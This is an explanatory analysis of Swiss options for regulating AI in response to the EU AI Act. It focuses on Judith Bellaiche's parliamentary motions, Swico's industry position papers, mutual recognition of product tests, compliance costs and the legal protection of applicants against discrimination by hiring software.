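# Judith Bellaiche and Swico on how Switzerland should respond to the EU AI Act

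## What is Switzerland deciding, and who are Bellaiche and Swico?

Switzerland is not a member of the European Union, but many of its firms sell there. The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence in force since 1 August 2024, sets duties according to how risky a system's use is. Switzerland has no equivalent law. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, had to decide whether to copy the Act, align with parts of it or go its own way. In February 2025 it chose a middle course. It will ratify the Council of Europe's AI Convention, an international treaty, and amend existing Swiss laws where the treaty requires it. Officials are still drafting the bill.

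Judith Bellaiche, a lawyer, sat in the National Council, the larger chamber of the Swiss parliament, for the Green Liberal Party (GLP) from 2019 to 2023. Throughout that time she also ran Swico, the business association of the Swiss information technology and internet industry. Swico does not want Switzerland to pass a law specifically on AI. How much the choice matters to Swico's members depends on what the EU already requires of Swiss firms.

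### What the EU AI Act asks of a Swiss firm

The European Commission usually pictures the Act as a pyramid with four levels of risk. The top level covers practices that the Act bans, including social scoring and, with narrow exceptions, software that infers employees' emotions. High-risk systems come next and carry the heaviest duties short of a ban. A system is high-risk if it is part of a product that EU law already subjects to outside testing, such as a medical device or a lift, or if its use appears on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring, education, border control and policing. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as telling chatbot users that they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes. The Act places almost no duties on all other systems, such as spam filters. Makers of general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, face separate rules that do not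 fit the pyramid well.

Suppose a company in Winterthur writes software that ranks job applicants and wants to sell it to an employer in Munich. Hiring is on the list of high-risk uses, so the company, as the system's provider, must manage risks over the system's whole life, check the training data for errors and bias, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and supply instructions. It must also make the software adequately accurate and secure, and design it so that a person can oversee and override it. The system then undergoes a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets these requirements. The provider does this check itself for hiring software, while an outside body usually does it for medical devices. The company signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark, enters the system in an EU database and, because it has no seat in the EU, appoints a representative there.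 After the sale, it must keep monitoring the system and report serious incidents. The employer, as the system's deployer, must follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the logs. The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small firms.

The Act applies to the company even though it is based in Switzerland. Article 2 covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it, so the Act would still apply if the Winterthur company kept the software on its own servers and sent the employer only a shortlist. It is unclear how broad this second rule is. The Act's preamble refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, which would exclude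 a firm whose output is used there unintentionally, but Article 2 does not include that word.

A firm that offers its high-risk system only in Switzerland or other non-EU countries stays outside the Act. In *Part 23* (2025) of its series on AI, the Swiss law firm VISCHER writes that many Swiss companies will want to enter the EU market, but most of them will not offer high-risk systems. It adds that Swiss buyers are unlikely to choose products that were not also built for the EU, so the Act will shape what people use in Switzerland whatever the Swiss legislature does. Both are judgements from legal practice, unsupported by a count of firms.

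Switzerland and the EU have a mutual recognition agreement to accept each other's product tests and certificates, but by February 2025 the EU had been blocking updates to it for several years for political reasons. VISCHER concludes that Swiss suppliers of high-risk AI will have to get any outside certificate they need from the EU.

The Act's bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and its rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days earlier and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026 in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as the hiring software from Winterthur, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028. So at the end of 2026 no firm,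 Swiss or otherwise, has had to meet the part of the Act that Swiss critics and supporters argue about most, and estimates of its cost are forecasts.

### One law for all sectors, or many

The EU AI Act is a horizontal law, which means it covers AI in all sectors. The alternative is sector-specific regulation, which adds rules on AI to the existing laws of each field, such as medicine, finance or transport. Switzerland has mostly regulated by sector. Its financial supervisor, FINMA, is developing its approach to AI from existing financial law, and the government is preparing rules for approving self-driving systems.

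In practice, horizontal and sector rules mix. The EU's horizontal law relies on older product laws for medical devices and machinery. Switzerland's Data Protection Act applies across the economy and already covers some uses of AI. When a machine alone makes an important decision about someone, that person must be told and can ask for a human to review it. A horizontal law gives everyone the same vocabulary and leaves fewer gaps, but its definition of AI may cover harmless software. Sector rules can fit their field closely, but they may leave no one in particular responsible for a problem that occurs in every field, such as discrimination by software.

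### The options in the federal report

The Federal Council had long held that existing law was enough. In 2019, a working group of federal departments found the general legal framework sufficient in principle, though some areas of application needed work. Generative AI and the negotiations in Brussels and Strasbourg followed. On 22 November 2023, the Federal Council ordered a survey of possible approaches, due by the end of 2024. It left the outcome open but asked for approaches compatible with both the EU AI Act and the AI Convention.

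The result was the *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation*, dated 12 February 2025, which the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM) prepared with the foreign ministry. OFCOM compared 20 countries and found that no approach clearly prevailed. As of autumn 2024, very few of them outside the EU had binding AI-specific law. OFCOM assessed the Swiss options by how well they would strengthen the country as a place for innovation, protect fundamental rights (including economic freedom) and raise public trust in AI.

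The most modest option was to keep amending individual laws as needed, without ratifying the Convention. The weakness, OFCOM noted, was that the federal government would still have no coordinated approach to problems that cut across sectors, beyond the usual consultation procedures.

The middle option was to ratify the AI Convention and adapt Swiss law to it. The minimal version would place heavier obligations on the state than on private firms, while the fuller version would place similar obligations on both.

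The most far-reaching option added rules in line with the EU AI Act on top of the Convention. Swiss companies would then work under the same conditions as their EU competitors, and OFCOM thought this could make Swiss products with AI components easier to sell in the EU. This option would also bring a high level of regulation to Switzerland. Each option contains the one before it, so VISCHER nicknamed them mini, midi and maxi.

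### The AI Convention and the decision of February 2025

The Federal Council took the middle option on the day OFCOM's report appeared. In its notice of the decision, *AI regulation* (2025), it adds that work on rules for specific sectors such as healthcare and transport will continue. Changes to the law are to be as sector-specific as possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Self-regulation, meaning rules such as codes of conduct that an industry or firm sets for itself, is to cover the rest.

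The Council of Europe, which adopted the Convention in May 2024, is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the EU. OFCOM says Switzerland played a key role in developing the treaty. The EU AI Act, as VISCHER explains, is a product safety law that governs the sale and use of particular forms of AI. The Convention gives states general aims for the use of AI where it affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and leaves them much room in how to reach those aims. It permits bans but does not require them, and it exempts national security and defence entirely. When Switzerland revised its Data Protection Act, it likewise implemented a Council of Europe treaty rather than copying the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

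Public authorities will have to comply with whatever follows from the Convention, but the consequences for private firms are much less certain. The federal lawyers concluded that the Convention must bind private parties only where fundamental rights have a direct or indirect effect between them. Such cases include equal pay, racial discrimination, data protection and surveillance at work. They do not include a malfunctioning robot lawnmower or a smart fridge that picks the wrong temperature, and the lawyers did not regard purely economic damage from faulty AI as a violation of fundamental rights in itself.

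VISCHER predicted a handful of changes from this. People would gain rights over decisions that a machine prepares and a human merely signs off, which the special rules on automated decisions don't currently cover. Some AI-generated content would need a label. Public bodies would have to register the AI they use and assess its likely effects on people beforehand, and certain private projects might need such an assessment too. Existing authorities would supervise. This is one law firm's reading, made before there was any draft. VISCHER said that nobody yet knew how ambitiously Switzerland meant to implement the treaty, and the Federal Council's decision left open how heavy the duties on private firms would be.

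### A timetable that has slipped

The Federal Council wanted a draft law ready for consultation by the end of 2026, and the Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* still gives that date. During consultation, cantons, parties and associations comment on the draft before it goes to parliament. On 28 October 2026 the Federal Council took note of an interim report on the work, and the draft is now due in spring 2027, according to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment.

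The AI work that the government presented in October was on the voluntary side and binds no one. Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) describes the two documents that OFCOM published. One is an inventory of current and planned AI measures in each sector, based on a survey of all federal agencies. The other is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code of conduct. According to OFCOM, the guide offers ready-made passages at three levels of detail and suggests a procedure for drawing up the commitments.

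A Swiss consultation normally lasts at least three months. The government then revises its draft, both chambers of parliament debate it, and citizens can force a referendum on the result with 50,000 signatures. Swiss rules are therefore very unlikely to be in force by 2 December 2027, even though the EU has given its own firms more time. A Swiss company that sells hiring software in Germany will very probably have to comply with the EU's rules before Swiss ones take effect.

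### Swico and Bellaiche

In 2024 Swico had over 750 members, ranging from start-ups to established companies. It describes them as developers, providers, hosts and users of AI, so it represents both firms that would have a provider's duties under the EU Act and firms that would have a deployer's. An older profile, digitalday.swiss' *Swico*, put the membership at more than 650 companies, with 56,000 employees and annual sales of 40 billion francs. They worked in hardware, software, hosting, consulting and digital marketing and, more peripherally, in home electronics, photography and printing. Such an association has an obvious interest in light rules at home, as its exporting members do in access to the EU market.

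Bellaiche became Swico's managing director on 1 May 2019, according to Zonebourse's *Postes actifs de Judith Bellaiche*. Zonebourse is a financial data site, not an authority on Swiss associations, but the date agrees with later press reports that she held the post for about five years. In autumn 2019, voters in the canton of Zurich elected her to the National Council, where she served from 2 December 2019 to 3 December 2023. Holding both roles was not irregular, since the Swiss parliament is part-time, most members have other work, and they must declare their interests. RegHorizon's *Judith Bellaiche*, a speaker's profile from those years, presents the double role as an advantage because it links politics and the industry. But it also makes it harder to tell whose view a statement expressed, since between 2019 and 2023 Bellaiche could speak as a member of parliament, as a Green Liberal or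 as the head of a trade association.

Bellaiche no longer runs Swico, although some online profiles still list her there. Moneycab, a Swiss business news site, reported on 28 February 2024 that she had decided to leave and that the board had set up a committee to find her successor. On 17 May it reported that Jon Fanzun would take over on 1 August. Fanzun had been secretary general of the FDP, the centre-right Liberals, a post that went to Jonas Projer that April (The Swiss Times, *Jonas Projer has been elected as the new FDP Secretary General*, 2024). Swiss Graph's *Jon Fanzun* lists him as Swico's general manager, based on commercial-register data.

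Swico published its main paper on AI during this changeover. Abgottspon (2024), in *Position paper Switzerland*, reported on it on 5 July, more than four months after the news of Bellaiche's departure and a few weeks before Fanzun took over. Swico's president and its head of legal and public affairs signed the paper, but Bellaiche did not, so it is not evidence of what she thinks.

Bellaiche's speeches and motions in parliament need to be read with a different caution, because everything she said about the AI Act as a member of the National Council concerned a draft. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU's negotiators reached their political agreement on the night of 8 December 2023, five days after her term ended. The final text is dated 13 June 2024. The draft changed a good deal before then. For example, the Commission's original proposal had no rules for general-purpose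 models.

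## What have Bellaiche and Swico said Switzerland should do?

Bellaiche wanted the Swiss government to have a say in the EU's digital rules while Brussels was still writing them. Swico wants Switzerland to rely on existing statutes and the industry's own codes instead of passing a law on AI. These views are compatible but address different questions. Few of Bellaiche's own statements on the EU AI Act are easy to find. The best evidence of her view is one motion from her time in parliament, which an industry association and a law firm have paraphrased.

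### A motion to take part in EU rule-making

In 2021 Bellaiche, who was then both a member of the National Council and the head of Swico, submitted motion 21.3676, which would bind the government only if both chambers of parliament adopted it. The Swiss Parliament lists it under a title that translates as "Mandate to take part in the European regulation of digitalisation". The motion asked the government to work out a position on three EU projects and to get involved where possible, according to *Rückblick Herbstsession Ständerat* (2023), a review of parliamentary business by digitalswitzerland, an association that promotes digitalisation. The projects were the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms; the Digital Markets Act, which covers very large technology firms; and the AI Act. The AI Act may not have been the main concern, since an earlier digitalswitzerland summary of the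 motion, *Weitere Geschäfte mit Digitalbezug* (2023), singles out the other two and does not mention AI.

According to the law firm Härting's summary of her reasons, Bellaiche argued that Switzerland had to keep its own sovereignty in view while the EU was pressing so many new rules on it. She warned that if Switzerland kept waiting, it could lose touch with digital markets and become too dependent on the EU. She also wanted the government to settle who was responsible for the subject. According to RegHorizon's profile of her, she urged the government to join the EU's regulatory discussions because she sensed a coming gap between Switzerland and other economies. The profile is not in her own words and does not specify whether she meant a gap in law or in competitiveness.

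Switzerland could lobby Brussels over the draft and still choose to adopt all, part or none of the result, so none of this amounts to asking it to copy EU law. Lobbying mattered because the Act would bind exporters such as the Winterthur company whatever the Swiss parliament decided, and only a change to the EU's text could have lightened their duties there. Switzerland has no vote on that text, which the phrase "where possible" in the motion seems to reflect.

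In Härting's account, the idea of adopting EU rules comes from the Federal Council, not Bellaiche. The Council replied that it was following European legislation closely and saw adopting the rules, perhaps with Swiss adaptations, as a chance to put the country in a good starting position. But it saw no need to act yet, because the EU's work was not far enough advanced. The disagreement was mainly about timing. The government wanted to wait until the rules had settled so that it would know what it was responding to, while Bellaiche wanted to act sooner because there would be little left to influence by then.

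The National Council adopted the motion in the special session of May 2023, despite a recommendation to reject it, which digitalswitzerland (2023) had noted beforehand. The Council of States, the smaller chamber, had the motion on its agenda for 18 September, according to the Swiss Parliament (2023), and rejected it during that autumn session, so the motion failed. Approval would have come very late for the AI Act anyway, since the EU's negotiators reached their political agreement less than three months later.

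### The motion against chat scanning

Bellaiche opposed the EU's plan to make messaging services scan their users' chats for child abuse material. In 2022 she submitted motion 22.4113, which asked the Federal Council to protect the privacy of people in Switzerland, as the constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights require. *The Federal Council Should Protect the Population from EU Surveillance* (The Swiss Times, 2023) reports that she accepted that the scanning had a legitimate purpose but considered it a foreseeable violation of rights. The National Council passed the motion in September 2023 by 114 votes to 24, with 21 abstentions, and sent it to the legal affairs committee of the Council of States, according to digitalswitzerland (2023).

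The Federal Council had again asked parliament to reject Bellaiche's motion, and again because it was unclear what form the EU's rules would take. One of her two motions leaned towards taking part in EU law and the other towards defending against it, but in both she wanted the government to commit itself early. Neither motion shows whether she thought Switzerland should impose duties like the EU's on high-risk AI systems.

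The Green Liberals' parliamentary group came closer to that question in its paper *Für eine chancenorientierte Digitalisierung* (7 May 2023). Bellaiche belonged to the group, but the paper names no author, so it is evidence of the party's view and only weak evidence of hers. The group welcomed that worries about AI had not led to excessive regulation in Switzerland. It wanted rules to be technology-neutral, targeting unwanted results or harm rather than particular technologies wherever possible. It accepted that some uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons, might need regulation in the medium term. It said firms should not have to disclose all their algorithms, but should be open about what an algorithm is for, how it works and what data it uses.

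The group complained that EU and American digital rules sometimes apply to people and firms in Switzerland and even conflict with Swiss law, and it called for a quick solution to those conflicts. It cited the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act, chat scanning and the American Cloud Act as examples, but not the AI Act, which was still a draft.

### What Swico asked for in July 2024

Adrian Müller, Swico's president, and Simon Ruesch, its head of legal and public affairs, signed Swico's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Schweiz* (2024). They describe Switzerland as at a crossroads. It can follow the EU and put risks first, or turn towards the United Kingdom and the United States and put opportunities and innovation first. Swico prefers the second option. Its main legal demand is that Switzerland not adopt a "pure AI technology law", meaning a statute devoted to the technology as such.

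Swico says the authorities should first apply existing laws, and it lists the following: the Data Protection Act, the bans on discrimination in the constitution and the criminal code, the protection of personality rights, the law against unfair competition, and labour law. Where these laws fall short, the authorities should amend them only at that point. Swico wants any new rules to be based on principles, with regulators in each sector, above all self-regulating bodies, working out the details. Its model is the UK, where the government chose five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and redress) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields.

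So Swico is open to some legislation. It writes that amendments to existing laws would "largely" be enough to close any gaps, which leaves a little room for measures beyond those amendments. A bill that changed several statutes at once would be compatible with Swico's demand, and the Federal Council chose roughly that course seven months later.

Swico also says that a Swiss solution cannot be completely detached from the AI Convention or the standards of important partners, because Swiss firms must be able to trade with the EU, the United States and India. In its paper, Swico praises Switzerland's part in negotiating the Convention but does not demand ratification. It also wants Swiss diplomats to make AI a priority and to use Geneva, with its many international organisations, to promote rules that favour innovation. This resembles Bellaiche's idea that Switzerland should help write the rules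 it will have to live with, but it focuses on Geneva rather than the EU, which had finished its text by July 2024.

Swico also says the Swiss framework should always admit AI systems that already meet stricter EU requirements, and that it must not go beyond EU regulation or contain requirements that the EU does not have. Swico calls such an extra requirement a "Swiss finish". For example, a Munich firm whose hiring software complies with the AI Act should be able to sell the same product in Bern without an additional Swiss test. The Winterthur company would also benefit, since it could build one version for both markets.

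Switzerland can decide alone to let in EU-compliant systems, but this falls short of mutual recognition because the EU would not have to accept Swiss certificates in return. The decision would help Swiss buyers and foreign suppliers at once, but it would help Swiss exporters only to the extent that it spared them a second set of rules at home.

Under these demands, Swiss law could require less than the EU AI Act, but nothing more or different. Elsewhere in the paper, Swico is proud that Switzerland can set its own rules despite its close ties to the world economy. The ban on a Swiss finish would mostly limit that freedom to requiring less than the EU does. The ban would also be difficult to apply in practice, which the paper does not discuss. Rules that Swiss lawmakers write separately into labour, data protection and medical law will use Swiss concepts, and each could differ from the EU's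 in some detail. Someone would have to compare every rule with the Act, even though Switzerland had decided not to adopt it.

Swico also asks for room to experiment, including sandboxes, where firms can try out new products under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed. It wants the state to remove obstacles to innovation, and counts growing complexity and regulation itself among them. The rest of the programme has little to do with the AI Act. Swico wants easily accessible AI courses for the general public, more investment in AI research and closer cooperation between universities and industry. It also says an AI economy depends on powerful cloud services, a broad 5G network, access to data and a resilient electricity supply.

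### The self-regulation Swico has in mind

Swico's proposal relies heavily on self-regulation. It argues that firms and industries are close to the market and can respond to new technology faster than a legislature. Swico therefore wants lawmakers to act only where self-regulation "undisputedly" fails to solve a new problem adequately. That condition is very hard to meet, since on a literal reading an industry could block it by disputing the failure.

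The paper points to several existing efforts, including Swico's own code of conduct. This general code commits members to ethical standards above what the law requires, on matters such as integrity and social and environmental sustainability. It dates from January 2015, almost eight years before ChatGPT appeared, and Swico does not describe any AI provisions in it.

Swico's Digital Ethics Circle is closer to the subject. Swico set it up in 2020, when Bellaiche was managing director, to inform members and other interested people about the ethics of digital technology. The paper does not mention her in connection with the circle, so we know only that it began during her tenure. Among other things, the circle has published a leaflet on seven pitfalls in using ChatGPT and similar tools, with practical advice for anyone who uses them. This advice may well prevent mistakes, but it is not binding.

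Most of the other examples come from individual companies. Zühlke, an engineering firm, offers clients a framework for using AI responsibly from the start of a project. Microsoft has safety standards and tests for developing AI, Anthropic researches how its models work internally, and IBM, Meta and Google have published guidelines. Several American firms made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. The AI Alliance, which promotes responsible AI, includes companies as well as the two federal institutes of technology and CERN. Swico cites these efforts as proof that the industry acts on its own initiative. It describes no outside audit, complaints procedure or penalty for any of them, and several come from firms based far from Switzerland.

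Swico applied the same principle in a dispute outside AI. In 2026 parliament was considering whether to require cloud and hosting services to report child abuse material, and Swico recommended rejecting the proposals. In its review of the spring session, *Sessionsrückblick Frühjahrssession 2026* (2026), Swico said that existing law and its separate code of conduct for hosting firms were sufficient. After hearing from the industry, a committee dropped the blocking duties in the original motion, but parliament still instructed the government to create a reporting duty. Swico now wants that duty to be technology-neutral, to protect those who report from liability, and not to require companies to search customers' data.

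### Copyright and the statements of 2025 and 2026

The Federal Council's decision of February 2025 gave Swico much of what it had campaigned for in its 2024 paper. Swico's next paper on AI, *KI & Urheberrecht* (26 September 2025), therefore defends the government's course. It welcomes the government's AI strategy and applies the earlier reasoning to copyright. The paper lists Ruesch as the contact and does not carry Müller's signature.

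Swico accepts that copyright still applies in the age of AI, but argues that training a model on other people's texts and pictures is not copying under Swiss copyright law, because the model learns patterns and relationships from legally available material. Authors and publishers who object can put their work behind a paywall, or use a small file or tag on their website to tell particular AI crawlers to stay away. Swico therefore sees no urgent need to legislate, though it says it is open to a well-informed discussion. It repeats its objection to a Swiss finish, warning that special Swiss rules would add a second regulatory burden and make it practically impossible to train large language models in the country, which would affect research as well as trade.

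Two months later Swico had accepted that parliament would probably act. Petra Gössi, a member of the Council of States, had proposed a motion to better protect intellectual property against misuse by AI. In a preview of the coming session, Swico (2025) recommended adopting an amended version, which requires the government to also consider Switzerland's position as a place for innovation and business when it carries out the motion. This was a modest shift from seeing "no urgent need", since Swico still preferred existing law but was now trying to influence the terms of a new one.

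The government had also proposed that online services should pay media companies for showing short extracts of their articles, and a National Council committee wanted to fold this bill into the work on the Gössi motion. Swico criticised the committee's idea in November 2025, but by spring 2026 it supported the request to send the bill back and link it to the motion. It still opposed the payment itself, which it calls a "link tax". Swico again argued that Switzerland would be acting alone, because the bill would cover even very short extracts, which EU law does not.

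The same review lists Swico's positions on other proposals for state action on AI. Swico backed a request for the government to examine how high-quality data could make AI more trustworthy, and a motion to make federal data reusable for that purpose. It opposed a motion on sovereign digital infrastructure because it saw no concrete gap in the law for the motion to fill. It also opposed a study of how AI might affect jobs and tax revenue, fearing that the study would lead to a "robot tax". The National Council ordered the study by 100 votes to 88.

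The entry most relevant to the EU AI Act is one line long. A member of the Council of States had asked the government what Switzerland would do now that the EU was relieving its businesses through the Digital Omnibus, the amendment that later postponed the Act's high-risk duties. Swico called the government's answer unsatisfactory for the digital economy, presumably because it wanted similar relief at home. In 2024 it had asked that Swiss rules never be stricter than the EU's. Once the EU loosens its rules, a Swiss provision modelled on the older text can become stricter than the EU's, a "Swiss finish", even if Switzerland doesn't change it. The officials drafting the bill for spring 2027 would have to keep checking it against an EU law that is still changing.

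## How strong are Swico's reasons for not copying the EU AI Act?

Swico argues that Switzerland can keep its export markets without an AI law, that such a law would burden firms, that existing law covers most problems, and that a focus on opportunities will bring growth. The export argument is strong, at least for now. The growth argument is the weakest, because the figures behind it do not measure the effect of regulation.

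### What a copy would do for exporters

More than half of Swiss exports go to the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland in no rush to tame artificial intelligence* (2025). Exporters must comply with the EU AI Act there whether or not Switzerland copies it, so a Swiss version would not by itself spare them any work. It would help them only if the EU accepted checks done in Switzerland, which is the purpose of mutual recognition.

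Under the mutual recognition agreement, a Swiss lift maker, for example, can have a lift examined once by a recognised testing body and then sell it in both Switzerland and the EU. The EU accepts this because Swiss rules for lifts are equivalent to its own. In its *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024), the Federal Office of Justice (Bundesamt für Justiz) explains that whenever the EU substantially revises its rules for a sector, Switzerland has to adapt its law and the two sides have to update the agreement's chapter on that sector.

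The AI Act applies directly in ten of the agreement's product sectors, including machinery, medical devices, toys, lifts and radio equipment. The check on high-risk AI in these products becomes part of the ordinary product test. Until the agreement includes the Act's requirements, a body in the EU must do the AI part of the test, and the Swiss maker must appoint a representative in the EU. The Federal Office of Justice describes these obligations as new technical barriers to trade.

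The agreement does not cover hiring software, and the Winterthur company checks its own product, so there is no outside certificate to recognise. Mutual recognition therefore matters a good deal to makers of medical devices and machines, but much less to a firm that sells only human resources software.

The best objection to Swico concerns manufacturers. The EU accepts another country's certificates only if that country's law is equivalent to its own, so Switzerland would give up the chance of recognition by refusing to align with the Act. But the case of medical devices shows that equivalent law is not enough. The EU adopted new rules for these devices in 2017, and Switzerland passed matching legislation. When the EU rules took effect in May 2021, the EU refused to update its mutual recognition agreement with Switzerland because talks on their wider relationship had stalled. Swiss manufacturers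 then had to go to EU testing bodies. The Federal Office of Justice expected that even if Switzerland modelled its AI law on the Act, the EU would not recognise Swiss checks until the two sides updated the agreement. That was the position in August 2024, and it depended on negotiations that were still under way.

Data protection is a more encouraging precedent, but it relies on a procedure that the AI Act lacks. The European Commission can decide on its own that a foreign data protection law is adequate. It has recognised Swiss data protection as adequate since 2000 and confirmed this in January 2024, so firms can send personal data from the EU to Switzerland without extra safeguards. Without such a procedure for AI, Swiss manufacturers need the agreement.

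This is a strong case against copying the whole Act now, but a weaker one against copying parts of it later, because mutual recognition would require Switzerland to match only the Act's relevant product rules. Switzerland could adopt those rules for medical devices and machinery once the EU was ready to update the agreement, and leave out the rules on hiring, credit scoring and policing. This would suit the sector-by-sector approach Swico favours, but Swico's 2024 paper does not discuss it.

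### Who saves and who pays twice

The Winterthur company's compliance costs illustrate the burden of each approach. Let E be the cost of making its CV-screening software comply with the EU Act. Let A be the cost of complying with targeted Swiss amendments, such as a duty to tell rejected applicants that software prepared the decision. Let D be the cost of complying with separate Swiss rules that differ from the EU's, such as a second bias test with its own method and paperwork.

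| | Swiss copy of the Act | Targeted amendments | Different Swiss rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winterthur company, selling in Switzerland and the EU | E, plus any Swiss forms | E + A | E + D |
| Company selling only in Switzerland | E | A | D |
| Munich company, selling in both markets | E, plus any Swiss forms | E + A | E + D |
| Swiss employer using the software only at home | A deployer's duties, as in the EU | Whatever the amendments require | Separate Swiss duties |

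The Winterthur company pays E in every case. A copy would cost it little extra, and could be cheaper than targeted amendments if those required something that the EU does not. The "Swiss forms" arise because a literal copy would come with its own database and require foreign providers to appoint a representative in Switzerland. Most of this duplication would disappear if Switzerland admitted systems that already comply with EU rules, as Swico asks.

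Of the companies, only the one that sells solely in Switzerland saves money, because it pays A instead of E. Swiss employers would save too, and they far outnumber the makers of hiring software. Both exporters would do worst under different Swiss rules, because they would pay twice. The compliance argument therefore applies to firms that operate only in Switzerland and gives exporters little reason to oppose copying the Act.

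How much those firms would save depends on E. PwC's *KI-Standort Schweiz* (2024), a white paper that the consultancy wrote with Swico and the business federation economiesuisse, warns that compliance costs could crush small firms and start-ups, but doesn't estimate them. The total saving also depends on how many firms sell high-risk systems only in Switzerland. If VISCHER is right that Swiss buyers will prefer products built for the EU as well, there may not be many.

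A copy would also be hard to keep identical. The European Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list without passing a new law, as the Federal Office of Justice points out, and Swiss law would have to follow quickly. Switzerland's federal structure is another obstacle. For example, the Act treats some software used in schools as high-risk, but the cantons are largely responsible for education, so a federal law could not cover it fully.

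The delay in the EU's technical standards is a further reason to wait. The standards are meant to tell companies in practical terms how to meet the Act's requirements, but the committee writing them fell behind schedule. Manuel Kugler of the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW) reports in its *Regulation meets innovation* that the European standards bodies shortened their usual procedure to finish by the end of 2026, and that committee members objected. His personal view is that Switzerland should regulate by sector as far as possible. The delay supports waiting more than it supports sector rules, because those need workable standards too.

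A company saves money by skipping bias checks, but that saving doesn't account for the harm rejected applicants may suffer. Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination* cites international research in which CV-screening tools favoured women in only 11 percent of cases and systematically disadvantaged Black men. Swico would reply that Swiss law already protects such applicants.

### Does existing law protect a rejected applicant?

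Swico's paper cites experts who stress that algorithmic systems do not usually create entirely new challenges. Its source is *Ein Rechtsrahmen für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), a position paper from the Digital Society Initiative that came out a year before ChatGPT. Thouvenin, Christen and fourteen colleagues developed it at a three-day workshop in August 2021. Swico also cites the position paper for its list of Swiss laws that already apply to AI and, together with a paper by economiesuisse, for the claim that amending existing laws would largely close any gaps.

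Florent Thouvenin, the 2021 paper's first-named author, is a professor of information law at the University of Zurich. Four years later, he and three other signatories of that paper wrote a legal opinion for two federal commissions, one on women's issues and one against racism. In the opinion, *Schutz vor algorithmischer Diskriminierung*, Braun Binder, Thouvenin and colleagues (2025) describe AI as posing a particular danger of discrimination. People usually cannot tell which characteristics a system relies on, and many employers may use the same product, so a single bias can affect many applicants. Software trained on decades of job applications may mark women down because employers mostly hired men in the past.

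The opinion examines equality law, data protection, labour law, the civil code and the criminal code. Nadja Braun Binder, a professor of public law in Basel, summed up the result for Swissinfo by saying, "There is no legal vacuum, but protection is fragmented." The constitution bans discrimination by origin or sex, but software can produce the same discrimination by using a postcode or a surname. This is almost impossible to detect in a single case, because the pattern shows only across many people.

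The laws on Swico's list would do little for a woman whom the Winterthur software wrongly rejects. The constitutional ban on discrimination mainly binds the state, and the criminal ban covers race, ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex. The Gender Equality Act, which Swico does not list, forbids sex discrimination in hiring. But it eases the burden of proof only in disputes over pay, promotion and dismissal, not hiring, so she would have to prove what the software did without being able to see inside it.

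Braun Binder and colleagues list several remedies. The authorities could make better use of existing rules. Parliament could regulate decisions that software largely prepares and a person merely completes, add a new principle to data protection law, or pass a general equal-treatment act. Braun Binder and Thouvenin publicly called for a general anti-discrimination law covering both the state and private firms. The interior minister, Elisabeth Baume-Schneider, told Swissinfo she took their recommendations seriously.

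This does not show that Thouvenin has changed his mind. The 2021 paper dealt with AI law in general and the 2025 opinion with discrimination. Discrimination is also an old problem, so AI can make it worse without creating an "entirely new challenge". In June 2021, months before the position paper, he, Braun Binder, Burri and other colleagues had already published *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), an article on the need for action in Swiss law. But if Swico still cites him for the view that existing law is largely sufficient, it now has to address what he has written since.

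The Federal Office of Justice takes a position between the two. It found that Swiss law applies fully to AI and that existing rules can, in principle, resolve the copyright and liability questions AI raises. Swico could fairly cite these findings. But the office also thought Switzerland would need additional rules to make AI systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and ensure oversight.

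Its analysis also shows why copying the AI Act would not close the gap that Braun Binder and Thouvenin describe. The Act gives individuals few rights. It is designed to support other EU laws, including those against discrimination, by making providers build compliant systems and giving authorities access to the evidence. If Switzerland copied the Act without also passing a general anti-discrimination law, providers would have to document their systems, but applicants would get only part of the protection. So Swico has a good case that an AI law is the wrong remedy, but a poor one that small adjustments are enough. A general equal-treatment act would be a major new law, though not the "pure AI technology law" that Swico opposes.

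### What the growth figures measure

In a 2024 paper, Swico says that AI could add 0.5 to 0.8 percent to Swiss economic growth each year. The estimate comes from a March 2024 study of generative AI by PwC's strategy arm. The figures are percentage points added to growth in the study's base case, in which Swiss GDP rises about 1.4 percent a year, from CHF 781 billion in 2023 to CHF 860 billion in 2030. With generative AI, GDP in 2030 would be CHF 25 to 50 billion (3 to 6 percent) higher, and annual growth would be 1.8 to 2.2 percent.

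The higher figures assume that companies and the government take dedicated steps to adopt generative AI effectively. The study's ambitious scenario assumes widespread use and correspondingly large productivity gains. The study therefore compares more adoption with less. To measure the effect of regulation, PwC would have had to compare Switzerland under two different AI laws and estimate how much each law slowed or encouraged adoption.

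Swico reprints another chart from the same study that makes the figures even harder to use against the AI Act. It shows the growth potential of Germany, Sweden, France and other EU members on the same scale as Switzerland's, from about 0.65 to 0.80 percent a year. PwC sorts the countries mainly by how well their industries suit generative AI, and having the Act does not put EU members below the chart's range. A third chart includes a call for "clear, internationally aligned regulation" to attract firms that benefit from AI.

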